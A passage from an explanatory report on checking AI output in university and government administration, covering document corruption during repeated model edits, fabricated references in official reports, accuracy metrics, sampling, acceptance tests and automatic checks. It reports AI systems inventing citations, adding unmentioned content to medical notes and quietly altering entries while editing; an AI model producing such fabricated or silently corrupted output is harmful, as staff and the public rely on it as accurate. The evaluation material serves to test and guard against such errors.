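The three best models lost 25% on average. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python programming was the only domain for which most models were ready.

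The models kept some documents almost perfect for several rounds and then lost 10 points or more in a single round trip, whereas a 25% loss spread evenly would come to about 1.4% per edit. These sudden losses account for about 80% of all the damage. At least one had occurred in 6.5% of Gemini's runs after the first round trip and in 38.1% after the tenth. An office that adopts the system after two clean trial edits therefore knows little about how the document will look after 20.

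Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it, keeping an entry but changing what it contained. A clerk who counts the entries in a ledger before and after an edit will notice a deletion but not a corruption. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors will pass a simple count.

Four GPT models did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools let a model search for a phrase and replace it without retyping the whole document, but the models still wrote files out themselves more often than they used code to change them. Laban and colleagues point out that their setup was not a state-of-the-art agent, so a better one might help.

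The test is harsher than office work in several ways. Its tasks rework much of the document, while an administrator is more likely to want a new date in one clause, and the researchers found that restructuring a text damages it more than local changes do. Nobody checked the documents between edits, whereas in an office a colleague might spot a ruined table. The model also received related but irrelevant files each time, and without them GPT 5.4 scored 77.8% after 20 edits. The score weights parts of a document differently, so a loss of 25% does not mean that a quarter of the sentences are false.

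The main test may understate errors in long documents, because its documents had at most about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a separate test, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% after the same number of edits on documents of 10,000 tokens. Many universities' academic regulations are longer than 10,000 tokens.

After the paper drew wide discussion, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) clarified that the paper aimed to develop ways of evaluating long delegated tasks, using a controlled method. A later benchmark, *DocOps* (2026), supports the paper's findings. It tested agents on files in their original formats and found that performance fell substantially when tasks required them to keep track of more steps or preserve a document's structure. Newer models will probably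 score higher on DELEGATE-52, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Even a much lower rate of damage would matter in a document that staff revise for years, because errors from each edit carry over into the next.

Reconciling a ledger with the bank statement will reveal a changed amount but not a payment moved from travel to equipment, because the total stays the same. A policy has no total to compare. If the twelfth revision of a transfer policy changes "C" to "C−", the sentence will still read well, and the next editor will assume the new grade is correct.

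One remedy is to let the model change only the passage that needs correcting. *PatchWrite* (2026) tried this on AI-drafted scientific articles, using software that kept a change only if the evidence supported it and the document still compiled. Readers compared 16 pairs of drafts in which the facts were supposed to stay the same. They preferred the narrowly edited draft every time, although both drafts had repaired the original fault. The articles were short and the test used one model. *PatchWrite* proposes the same method for contracts and compliance documents but did not test it on them.

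### Invented references in official reports

References follow a fixed pattern, so a language model can compose one for a work that does not exist. It has learned from many lists of authors, years, titles and journals, and can produce a new entry in which every part suits the subject. The authors are often real people because their names appear near that subject in the training text.

Fabricated references are becoming more common in research. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a Columbia University team found them in one in 277 papers added to PubMed, a medical database, in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rise may be due to more authors using AI rather than models inventing references more often.

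The best-documented administrative cases come from government, and two of them are from the same Canadian province. In August 2025 the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced a ten-year plan for schools and post-secondary education. Two education professors at Memorial University had led the work. Two weeks later the broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the plan's sources did not exist, and the government confirmed this, according to the local radio station VOCM (2025). One of the sources was a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) explains that the film was an invented example in the University of Victoria's style guide, used to show students how to format a citation.

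The education minister at the time, Bernard Davis, denied that anyone had used AI to write the plan. He added that 15 false sources out of 450 were only about 3% and did not hurt its credibility. That figure is a minimum error rate per reference, because it counts only the false references that people had found by then. It also treats all references as equally important. James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial, found that some of the plan's key statements rested on a single fake reference, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

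The education department, under a new government, later said that AI had generated the false references. The two professors said they could only assume that the errors arose after they had handed the report over. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports both statements. No one looked up every reference between the last edit and publication. The government hired an outside firm to review them all afterwards. A record of who had changed the text, and when, could have shown where the false references came from.

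In the second case, the province paid the consulting firm Deloitte $1.6 million for a plan to hire health workers. The government published the plan in May 2025, and six months later The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that it cited papers that do not exist. According to CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use*, one supposedly weighed the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas, a question that a hiring plan has to settle. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) notes that the fake studies carried real researchers' names. A checker who looked up only the names would therefore have been reassured, and would have had to search for the papers themselves to find the problem.

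The province had not checked the references before accepting the work. According to the news aggregator Ground News, it then asked Deloitte to verify the citations. This was a weaker check than the outside review of the education plan, because the firm was reviewing its own work. The month before, Deloitte's Australian branch had refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, also because of AI-related errors. In both cases, the client could have looked up the sources before paying.

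A year later Memorial University published its own disputed report, a review of its faculties and schools. A note in the report disclosed the use of AI as an "assistive tool" and said that members of the working group had verified all judgements, assessments, examples and recommendations, a list that does not include references. The blogger Barter (2026), in *MUN Provost Jennifer Lokash published report with incorrect citations*, reports a claim by an anonymous member of the university that only 18 of the 218 citations in one appendix linked to the specific document cited. About one in five links ended in a tag naming ChatGPT, which suggests that someone had copied those links from ChatGPT.

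The count comes from a single anonymous critic, and a citation without a link may still be correct. Barter also gives two examples in which the cited work exists but its DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, is wrong. One DOI leads nowhere, which software could have found in seconds. The other leads to a real chapter about mobile services instead of the cited work about merging university libraries in Finland. A program that tests only whether links work would have missed this error. Someone has to compare the title the DOI leads to with the title in the reference, and then read the work to see whether it supports the claim.

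A genuine source can contain false information. In May 2026 the accounting firm EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes that contained invented data, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. Anyone who had cited the study earlier could have given a working link and a well-known publisher for a false number. The checker therefore has to trace an important figure back to whoever collected the data.

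### Signs and checks

| How the output goes wrong | Visible sign | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread scan | Garbled words; usually none for digits | Compare the value with the image of the page; recalculate totals |
| Omission | Sometimes a gap or a low count | Start from the source and look for each item in the output |
| Blank field filled with a guess | None | Find where on the page the value appears |
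| Right data, wrong person | Sometimes a different name on the page | Compare the identifying details on every page with the record |
| Outdated or misapplied rule | None, unless the output gives the rule's date | Apply the current rule separately |
| Wrong answer from a chatbot | None that the office sees | Ask it test questions and compare the answers with current rules |
| Claim stronger than its evidence | Causal words such as "drove" or "because of" | Trace each claim to a figure or passage |
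| Invented reference | Sometimes a dead link | Find the work and read the part cited |
| Change of model or prompt | A shift in totals | Run the same cases before and after the change |
| Damage during editing | Usually none | Compare the new version with the old one, line by line |

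## Measuring accuracy

An accuracy figure is the number of outputs that match their reference answers divided by the number checked. To interpret it, a reader has to know what counted as one output, how the checker chose the sample and where the reference answers came from. A university that buys a "99% accurate" system may get one that makes a mistake in a quarter of its documents if each field, rather than each document, counted as one output.

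### What counts as one output

Suppose software extracts 30 fields from each transcript and gets each field right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 fields are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though the registrar has to correct 26% of the transcripts. To get 99% of transcripts completely right, the software would have to read 99.97% of fields correctly.

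Real errors often cluster, so more records are error-free than this calculation predicts. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports typing errors, before correction, at four medical research sites. At one site, 1.54% of the values were wrong. Each record held about 1,000 values, so randomly scattered errors would have reached practically every record, but only 44% of the people studied had at least one error in their record. Those records had 35 errors each on average. At another site, the affected records had fewer than two errors each. Because clustering varies this much, an office should count errors per field and per document separately and not calculate one rate from the other.

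The same errors can produce rates that differ by a factor of more than 50, depending on the unit counted. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) examined data entry from 398 questionnaires answered by Danish hip patients. A single typing of the tick-box answers into a database left eight errors. That is 2.01% of questionnaires, 0.17% of questions or 0.04% of fields, counting every box that a patient could have ticked as a field.

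Even when people use the same unit, they count errors differently. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, note that counting rules alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Some teams treat a date as wrong if it is a day off, while others allow several days. Some leave blank fields out of the total. Other figures have no clear unit. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *A Multi-Agent AI System for Automated High School Transcript Processing*, report 96.7% accuracy on 40 transcripts. This cannot be the share of transcripts that were correct, because 38 correct transcripts would be 95% and 39 would be 97.5%.

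### Precision and recall

A system can have high accuracy without finding any of the items it is meant to find. An archive project at UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, trained models to tag videos by subject. The tag "lawsuit" applied to 26 of the 324 videos. A model that never used this tag would be 92% accurate but would find none of the 26. For tags that applied to fewer than about 25 videos, the project's models had high accuracy but no usable score for finding the right videos.

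Two other measures reveal this kind of failure:

precision = correct items the system returned / all items it returned

recall = correct items the system returned / all items it should have returned

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 transcripts, 900 belong to people who already have a student record. The software links 880 transcripts to a record, and 871 of those links are right. Its precision is 871/880, or 99.0%, and its recall is 871/900, or 96.8%. Nine transcripts are in the wrong record, and 29 of the 900 are not in the record where they belong.

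These errors have different consequences. An applicant whose transcript seems to be missing will probably get a reminder and complain, but a stranger's grades in a file may go unnoticed until someone relies on them. A supplier can also improve one measure while making the other worse. If the software links transcripts only when the name, birth date and college all match exactly, its precision will rise, but it will leave more transcripts unlinked. An office should therefore ask for both figures and decide which error it can more easily tolerate.

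### What a sample can establish

Checking every output by hand would cost about as much as doing the work by hand, so offices check a sample. The error rate in a sample differs from the true rate by luck. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of samples. For an error rate p in a sample of n cases, the usual formula is:

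p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An office that finds 12 errors in 400 transcripts has a rate of 3%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.7%.

This formula breaks down when there are few errors. If the office finds none, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the software is perfect. It is better then to work from the chance of finding no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty transcripts without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. To show that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, an office would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

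An office that wants to estimate a rate to within a margin d can turn the first formula around:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The university has to estimate the error rate, p, beforehand, perhaps from a small trial. If it expects about 2% errors and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, it needs to check 753 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the sample to about 3,000. The total number of transcripts hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a university that receives 200,000 a year needs about the same sample as one that receives 20,000.

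These formulas require a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection. The first 300 transcripts in September may come mostly from nearby colleges whose layouts the software reads accurately. If staff pick cases that look odd, the sample will exaggerate the error rate and still miss errors that look normal. The formulas also require errors to be independent. If an office checks 300 fields from ten transcripts, one bad scan could ruin 30 of them, so the sample gives much less information than 300 fields from 300 transcripts.

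### Transcript matching at UC San Diego

UC San Diego's *Transcript Matching* describes a system the university uses daily to process about 60,000 transcripts a year. The software uses OCR to find identifying details on each transcript and gives every match a confidence score. The score indicates how likely the match is to be right and determines which matches go to staff. The university reports 99.86% accuracy on a validation sample of more than 3,700 records, with five errors. These figures are enough to calculate a confidence interval for the accuracy rate.

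The figure measures how accurately transcripts were matched to student records. It does not measure whether the grades and credits on a correctly matched transcript entered the database correctly.

Five errors in 3,700 records is a rate of 0.135%. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.04% to 0.32%. If the true rate were at the top of this range, samples of this size would average about 12 errors, and only 2.5% of them would have five or fewer. If it were at the bottom, they would average 1.6 errors, and only 2.5% would have five or more.

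At an error rate of 0.135%, the system would make about 81 errors a year in 60,000 transcripts, with an interval of 26 to 189. Even 189 errors would be a small share of 60,000 transcripts, but each error may affect two students. To estimate the error rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the university would have to check about 21,000 transcripts, or about a third of a year's total.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the university chose the records at random from the transcripts it normally receives. The page links to a validation note but does not itself explain how the records were chosen. UC San Diego's *TritonAI Strategy* warns that each of its results covers only the service and period shown. If the 3,700 records all came from one month, for example, they may include few of the foreign transcripts that arrive at other times of the year.

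It is also unclear from the page whether the figure includes the uncertain matches that staff resolved. If the university scored the software's best guess for every record before staff saw any, staff would correct some of the 81 errors, and fewer would reach student records. If it scored only the matches that the software passed without review, the rate applies only to those. If staff handled 10% of transcripts, for example, there would be about 73 errors in the remaining 54,000, plus any that staff made in the rest.

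If the university measured accuracy after staff had resolved the records in the review queue, all 81 errors would reach student records, and the software alone could be much less accurate than 99.86%. Suppose that staff resolved 370 of the 3,700 records, and that the software's best guess would have been wrong for half of those. Without staff, its accuracy would have been 94.9%. A university that mistook 99.86% for the software's own accuracy and cut the review queue to save money would get far more errors than it expected.

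The error rate that Paulsen and colleagues give for automated reading in the Danish questionnaire study is such a combined figure, because it reflects the work of both the scanner and its operator. When the scanner could not read an answer, it stopped until a person entered the right one. This happened for 20% of the handwritten answers on one scale.

How much UC San Diego's "five reported errors" reveal about accuracy also depends on how they were found. If someone compared all 3,700 matches with the student records, five is the full count, apart from any mistakes by the checker. But wrong matches often go unnoticed, so five is only a minimum if staff or students came across the errors by chance. The university plans to measure precision and recall, which would show how many errors are wrong links and how many are missed links.

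### Testing a system before buying it

An acceptance test is a trial that a system must pass before the buyer commits to it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined one from health care. Ontario's procurement agency wanted a list of approved AI note-takers, which listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the medical note. The agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated conversations, and medical professionals judged the notes.

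The notes from all 20 vendors the agency approved contained errors. Nine vendors' systems invented content, such as a plan for blood tests that nobody had mentioned or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six did so in both. These are counts of vendors, so they don't show how many errors a typical note contains.

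The medical professionals noticed these errors, but the errors had little effect on the scores. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points.

Two conversations are also too few to show that a note-taker is safe. One that makes an error in 78% of conversations would still get through two without an error about 5% of the time. A small test can still show that errors are common. A note-taker that made an error in 1% of conversations would have only about a 2% chance of making one in two conversations, so 17 failures among 20 vendors is strong evidence that missing details were not rare, at least in conversations like these.

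The vendors produced their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the notes, and recommends live demonstrations. A vendor that submitted the best of ten attempts would make its product look better than it is, even without editing the notes.

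A university can avoid these faults by running the test itself, on its own documents, which the vendor has not seen. It should use the settings that the office will use, score every attempt and fix a pass mark for accuracy in advance that no other merit can offset. It also has to decide how many errors to allow. The following table gives three tests that a system with a true error rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time:

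| Errors allowed | Cases to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

All three tests protect the university equally well against a bad system. The smallest takes the least staff time, but it rejects a quarter of systems that err only once in 1,000 cases. The larger tests reject fewer of these good systems. Whichever test the university chooses, it must not extend the test after seeing the results, because adding cases until a system passes gives a bad system several chances to pass by luck.

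### Separate samples for difficult groups

The same audit looked at an online identity service that uses facial recognition. A vendor's 2022 report had described a test group of 214 people as "too small" and insufficiently diverse. By the rule of three, even if a test on 214 people found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.4% overall. For a minority that made up 5% of the group, or 11 people, it could be as high as 24%.

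Foreign transcripts raise the same problem in admissions. Suppose a university receives 2,700 domestic transcripts and 300 foreign ones. The software gets 0.5% of the domestic transcripts wrong and 8% of the foreign ones. The overall error rate is 1.25%, which an administrator might accept without knowing that the software gets about one foreign transcript in 12 wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 foreign transcripts. If two of those were wrong, the interval for foreign transcripts would run from about 1% to 22%, which is too wide to be useful.

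The office should sample each group separately, for example by checking 300 domestic transcripts and all 300 foreign ones, and report the two rates side by side. If it also wants an overall rate, it has to weight each group by its share of the real workload, here 90% and 10%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 4.25%, more than three times the true rate.

A separate sample is especially important for a group that the system treats differently. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes software that researchers built to turn graduate applicants' transcripts into data. About half of the applicants came from institutions abroad, and a language model converted their averages to the American four-point scale if the transcript included a conversion key. A model can misapply the key even if it has read every grade correctly, and a sample of transcripts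 that were already on the American scale would not reveal that error. Handwritten records, repeated courses and students who have changed their names may also need separate samples.

### Errors that nobody has counted

Measuring precision is fairly easy, because the checker can look at each item the system returned. To measure recall, the checker must also know which items the system should have returned but didn't. Without a complete list of correct items, the checker may not count the missing ones.

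In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared human and AI screening for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer screened all 1,131 titles and abstracts for relevance. A team of four students also screened them, dividing the set among themselves. Versions of ChatGPT and Gemini screened the full set seven more times.

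Reading every paper in full to settle which were relevant would have taken too long. Instead, the researchers chose four of the nine screenings in advance, two by people and two by AI, and tried to obtain every paper that at least one of the four had kept. They obtained 859 of these 922 papers. The lead reviewer read those 859 and found 316 relevant.

The lead reviewer's recall on those 316 papers was 82.9%, and the student team's was 82.3%. ChatGPT's recall was 82.6% when it received the papers in batches of about 100, and it kept a similar number for full reading. When it received all 1,131 at once, it kept fewer and its recall was only 66.8%. The study did not isolate the effect of batch size, but an office that tests a system on small batches and then gives it a whole year's files at once may get much worse results than in the test.

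The four chosen screenings had all rejected the other 209 papers, and nobody read those in full. Any relevant paper among them is absent from the 316, so missing it doesn't lower any method's reported recall. A later AI run kept 13 of the 209. The researchers rechecked these and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant and two had deserved a full reading. They don't know whether those two were relevant, or how many others like them remain. The true recall of every method may therefore be lower than reported.

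University offices have the same blind spot when they use AI to select from a large pile. Suppose software picks 1,000 of 6,000 scholarship applications for a committee to read. The committee will soon notice unqualified applicants among the 1,000, but it will never see the qualified ones among the other 5,000. The office can estimate how many qualified applicants were rejected by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. If a sample of 300 contains no qualified applicants, then by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 50 students.

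Another way to estimate how many papers are missing is to compare two separate searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. In the gaze study, the lead reviewer kept 262 of the relevant papers, the student team kept 260, and 212 were in both sets. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be 262 × 260 / 212, or about 321, which is five more than the researchers had found. But this estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same papers, such as those with vague abstracts.

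Two runs of the same system can also have similar overall figures but decide many individual cases differently. Figalová and colleagues ran one ChatGPT screening twice with the same instructions and files. The two runs had almost the same recall but disagreed on 94 papers, including 29 relevant ones that only one run kept. If the papers had been scholarship applications, whether 29 qualified students reached the committee would have depended on which run the office used. An acceptance test should therefore process some of the same cases twice and count how many decisions change.

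### How accurate are clerks?

No office is free of errors, so AI has to be compared with the way people do the same work. Most measurements of clerks' errors come from medical research, where staff have long copied patients' data from paper into databases. Garza and colleagues collected 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and calculated an average error rate per field for each method. The last column below applies those rates to a document with 30 fields, assuming independent errors:

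| Method | Fields with an error | 30-field documents with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Two people type the data separately and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 4% |
| One person types the data | 0.29% | 8% |
| Software reads a scanned form | 0.74% | 20% |
| A person finds the data in a medical record | 6.57% | 87% |

Staff make far fewer errors when typing from a structured form than when searching a patient's notes for values and interpreting them. Their accuracy in reading transcripts from hundreds of colleges is probably in between. An AI system that gets 1% of transcript fields wrong would be less accurate than a typist with a standard form but might be more accurate than a person who has to find and interpret every value. Whether it is an improvement therefore depends on which of these jobs it replaces.

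Error rates also varied widely around the averages. For data taken from medical records, they ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%. Few of the studies compared methods directly, and Garza and colleagues suspect that teams with low error rates were more likely to report them. The figures are also old, and many current systems reject impossible values as a clerk types them.

UC San Diego's error rate of 0.14% is the share of transcripts that the software matched to the wrong student or to none. The average error rate for double data entry is also 0.14%, but that is the share of values typed wrongly, so the two figures don't show that the software is as accurate as two clerks. A fair comparison would need the error rate of the university's own staff when they matched transcripts by hand.

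A high rate of agreement between staff cannot substitute for this comparison. RTI's *How applying AI to academic transcript coding allows for processing more data* describes how the American research institute assigned standard subject codes to courses on college transcripts. In its traditional process, RTI had 10% of the data coded twice as a check. It then tried software that suggested five codes for each course, and coders chose the top suggestion nearly 70% of the time. They also agreed with each other more often than before. The suggestions may have helped them find the right code, but may also have led them to accept the same wrong one. Double coding can distinguish these effects only if the second coder works without seeing the suggestions.

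An office can measure its own baseline by giving the same transcripts to its clerks and to the software. Neither should see the other's answers, and a third person should check every difference against the original transcript. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.29% from one of 0.14%, the office needs both to read about 15,000 fields, or 500 transcripts of 30 fields each, and more if errors bunch together. The third person should also check a random sample of the fields on which the clerks and the software agree, since both may have misread the same smudged grade.

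## Checks that software can make

Software can check every output at almost no cost, while staff have time only for a sample. But a check adds little if it tends to fail on the same cases where the output is wrong. For example, a smudge that misleads both a clerk and a program will also mislead many automatic checks. A check is called independent if it does not have this tendency.

### Why independence matters

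Suppose software reads every transcript twice and compares the results, and each run gets 2% of the values wrong. If the errors are independent, both runs are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the values. Now suppose half of each run's errors come from bad scans, which cause the same errors in every run. Both runs are then wrong on that 1% of the values, plus about 0.01% by coincidence, which is about 25 times as many as before. Adding a third run would lower the share that every run gets wrong to 0.0008% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at about 1% with the bad scans.

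Each run is 98% accurate in both examples, so a check's own accuracy doesn't show how useful it is. An office needs to know how often the check fails when the output is wrong. In these examples, it fails 2% of the time when errors are independent and about half the time with the bad scans. Runs that share a bad scan also tend to produce the same wrong value, whereas comparing runs reveals most unrelated errors because the wrong values usually differ.

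The table runs roughly from the strongest check to the weakest:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a total or average | Misread amounts, grades and credits; most missing rows | Errors that cancel out; values outside the calculation |
| Look the value up in an official register | Numbers and names that do not exist | A real entry that belongs to something else |
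| Compare fields with each other | Contradictions, such as an end date before the start date | Wrong values that fit together |
| Apply type and range rules | Impossible values | Wrong but possible values; blanks that the rules allow |
| Require the source passage | Invented values and quotations | A real passage about something else; omissions |
| Ask a different model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that come from the document, the instructions or habits that models share |
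| Repeat the run | Random errors | Errors with a lasting cause |
| Ask a model to judge the output | Some conspicuous faults | Errors that the judge would make itself |

### Calculations, registers and rules

Ana's old college calculated her average of 3.01 from its own records before anyone scanned her transcript. Ordinary software can recalculate the average from the rows that the AI extracted and compare the two. If a speck made the AI read a B as a B−, the new average will be 2.98, and the mismatch will reveal the error. If the AI misread the printed average instead, the mismatch is only a false alarm.

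Some errors leave the average unchanged. Suppose Ana took nine 5-credit courses and the AI omits one in which she got a B. The other eight still average 3.01. The software should therefore also add up the credits, which would total 40 instead of 45. If the AI swaps her grades in chemistry and history, both the average and the credits stay right, although she may now seem to lack a prerequisite.

Recalculating a budget total can reveal misread lines only if the AI copied the printed total. If the AI instead adds up the lines it read, the budget will balance even when some of them are wrong. AI4RA's *nsf-award-notice-extraction-udm* (2026), a set of instructions from the University of Idaho's research administration project for reading National Science Foundation (NSF) award notices, tells the model to copy printed totals rather than recalculate them.

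Looking a value up in a register is also a strong check, because a bad scan at the university cannot affect a register that someone else maintains. A funder's database can confirm that an award number exists, but a misread digit may give the number of another real award, so the software should also compare the title and recipient. Software can look up rules as well. AI4RA offers a free tool that connects AI assistants to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, an online edition of US federal regulations. The assistant still has to find the right section and interpret it, which leaves more room for error than comparing two numbers.

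Software can also check whether fields contradict each other. AI4RA's *foa-checklist-extraction-udm*, which extracts data from funding announcements, requires that the dates be in order and that the expected number of awards times the largest possible award not exceed the total funding. Suppose a funder offers ten awards of up to $500,000 from a total of $5 million. The rule would catch a model that misread the maximum as $5 million, because ten awards would then come to $50 million, but it would miss a misreading of $50,000, because the awards would come to only $500,000.

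This rule can also reject correct data. A funder with $5 million might plan 20 awards of between $100,000 and $500,000, but 20 awards at the maximum would total $10 million, twice the funder's budget. The Idaho workflow enforces the rule through a prompt to a language model, which might change a correct figure to make it fit. Ordinary code could flag the conflict without changing the figures.

Type and range rules reject impossible values, such as a dollar amount in a date field. The Idaho team measured the effect of such rules in AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026), in which a model extracted data from 28 NSF award notices five times each. When the instructions only described the schema, none of the 140 outputs fitted it, mostly because the model renamed fields. When software forced the model to follow the schema, the model completed 138 outputs, all of which fitted.

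The values themselves hardly improved. AI4RA's *Extraction accuracy* (2026) compares them with reference answers for 24 of the notices. Agreement was 97.3% without the forced schema and 97.8% with it, though the second figure covers more fields. AI4RA warns that these figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because a second automated system produced the reference answers and no person had yet checked them.

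The 97.8% also leaves out blanks, because it counts only fields where both the model and the reference gave a value. On this measure, the start date matched in 19 cases out of 19. In another 99 outputs, the reference had a start date and the model left the field blank, which the schema allows. Across all the fields compared, the model left out 332 values that the reference had. If each of those counts as an error, agreement falls to 84.7%.

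Robison warns in the Idaho workshop that a schema can make an unjustified blank look like a confident answer, and these results support this. A simple rule that sends every award without a start date to a person would have caught all 99. According to AI4RA, another of the project's workflows has the model write "Not specified in the document" where information is missing. This at least makes the claim explicit, so someone can check it.

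### The transcript system in South Carolina

Torkian and Zhou built a system at the University of South Carolina that reads high school transcripts and uses a much weaker check than recalculation. Three agents read the transcripts and a fourth coordinates them. The first agent applies fixed patterns for known layouts. If the result seems incomplete, a second agent reads the text with GPT-4, and if the result still seems incomplete, a third analyses the image of the page.

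To decide whether a result is good enough, the system mainly looks for a grade average:

score = 0.45 × (average found) + 0.30 × (name found) + 0.25 × (more than 10 courses found)

Each bracket counts as 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The system found 30 courses per transcript on average. A result with a name, a wrong average and only 11 of a student's 30 courses would get the full score of 1.

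Torkian and Zhou report a strong correlation (0.89) between finding the average and overall accuracy. That is plausible if the software tends either to read a layout well or to fail on it completely. But some schools print the average in a header, where software can find it without reading any course rows, so finding it doesn't show that the software read those rows correctly.

Recalculating the average from the rows would give stronger evidence, because the result depends on every grade. With 30 equal courses, one B misread as a C lowers the average by 0.03. An average based on only 11 courses would rarely match the printed figure. The software would need to know each school's formula, since some schools give extra weight to advanced courses. Without the formula, the check would raise many false alarms.

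In a test on 40 transcripts, the system got every grade average right, which the paper calls a 100% "success rate". Forty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The paper also reports 96.7% accuracy, which is the share of extracted data that matched an expert's review, but it doesn't define the units of data it counted.

The paper's confidence interval, 94.2% to 98.8%, is about as wide as one would expect for 250 items, or six per transcript. The 40 transcripts contained about 1,200 courses, and counting each of them would have made the interval less than half as wide. The 96.7% may therefore describe a few main fields per transcript and be weak evidence of accuracy in the course rows. In a comparison with commercial products, the paper also lists 96.7% as the system's success rate, although it had defined success rate differently and reported it as 100%.

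Torkian and Zhou also argue that agreement between agents gives more confidence than any single agent can. However, the system stops calling agents once the result seems complete, and about 70% of the transcripts needed only the first agent, so they had no second reading to compare with the first.

### Pointers to the source

An office can require the AI to quote the passage that supports each value it returns. Software can then search the document for the passage and reject the value if the passage isn't there. It can also check whether an amount or date appears in the quoted passage. These checks catch most invented values with little effort.

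A quoted passage can appear in the source and still not support the claim. A call for proposals may have one deadline for letters of intent and another for full proposals, and the model may quote the wrong one accurately. Somebody has to read the passage to notice the mistake. The search normally runs on the OCR text, so if OCR has turned Ana's B into a B−, the software will find the B− in the place the model cited. The pointer should therefore take the reviewer to that place on the page image.

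The Idaho schema for award notices includes a reference to the section of the notice only for special conditions, such as a duty to keep separate accounts. A reviewer who doubts a date or an amount therefore has to search the notice for it.

### When repeated runs agree

Robison's workshop recommends running the same extraction at least three times. It advises staff to trust a deadline if the runs agree on it, and to have a person review a budget figure if they disagree. Participants try this with Vandalizer, an open-source tool that the University of Idaho developed with advice from research administrators there and at Southern Utah University. Cahoon, Layman and Tyler explain in *Introducing Vandalizer* that users set up tasks to extract data, write text or format results, and then link these tasks into workflows. The tool's website describes a final step in which the user checks the output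 against the source document.

The project's own results show the weakness of trusting agreement between runs. In AI4RA's *Evaluation run* (2026), five runs agreed on the award title in all 28 notices, but two of the agreed answers did not match the reference answers. All five runs left the title blank on one notice, and all five gave a title that differed from the reference on another. Under the workshop's rule, staff would have trusted both answers.

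A parallel test shows how such an error can arise. The model repeatedly wrote "Element A VITI System" for a laboratory instrument called AVITI. The extra space probably came from the OCR text, which the team reused for every run. The space does no harm here, but a misread digit in an award amount could be repeated in the same way, and comparing the runs would not reveal it. In AI4RA's earlier *Evaluation run* (2026), which did not enforce the schema, the start date field was missing from all 140 outputs, so a comparison of those runs would have shown perfect agreement on that field.

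*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports a larger test, in which seven models extracted measurements and experimental conditions from 18 articles on heart muscle, five times each. The models got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs and 4.4% wrong in all five. The other 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others.

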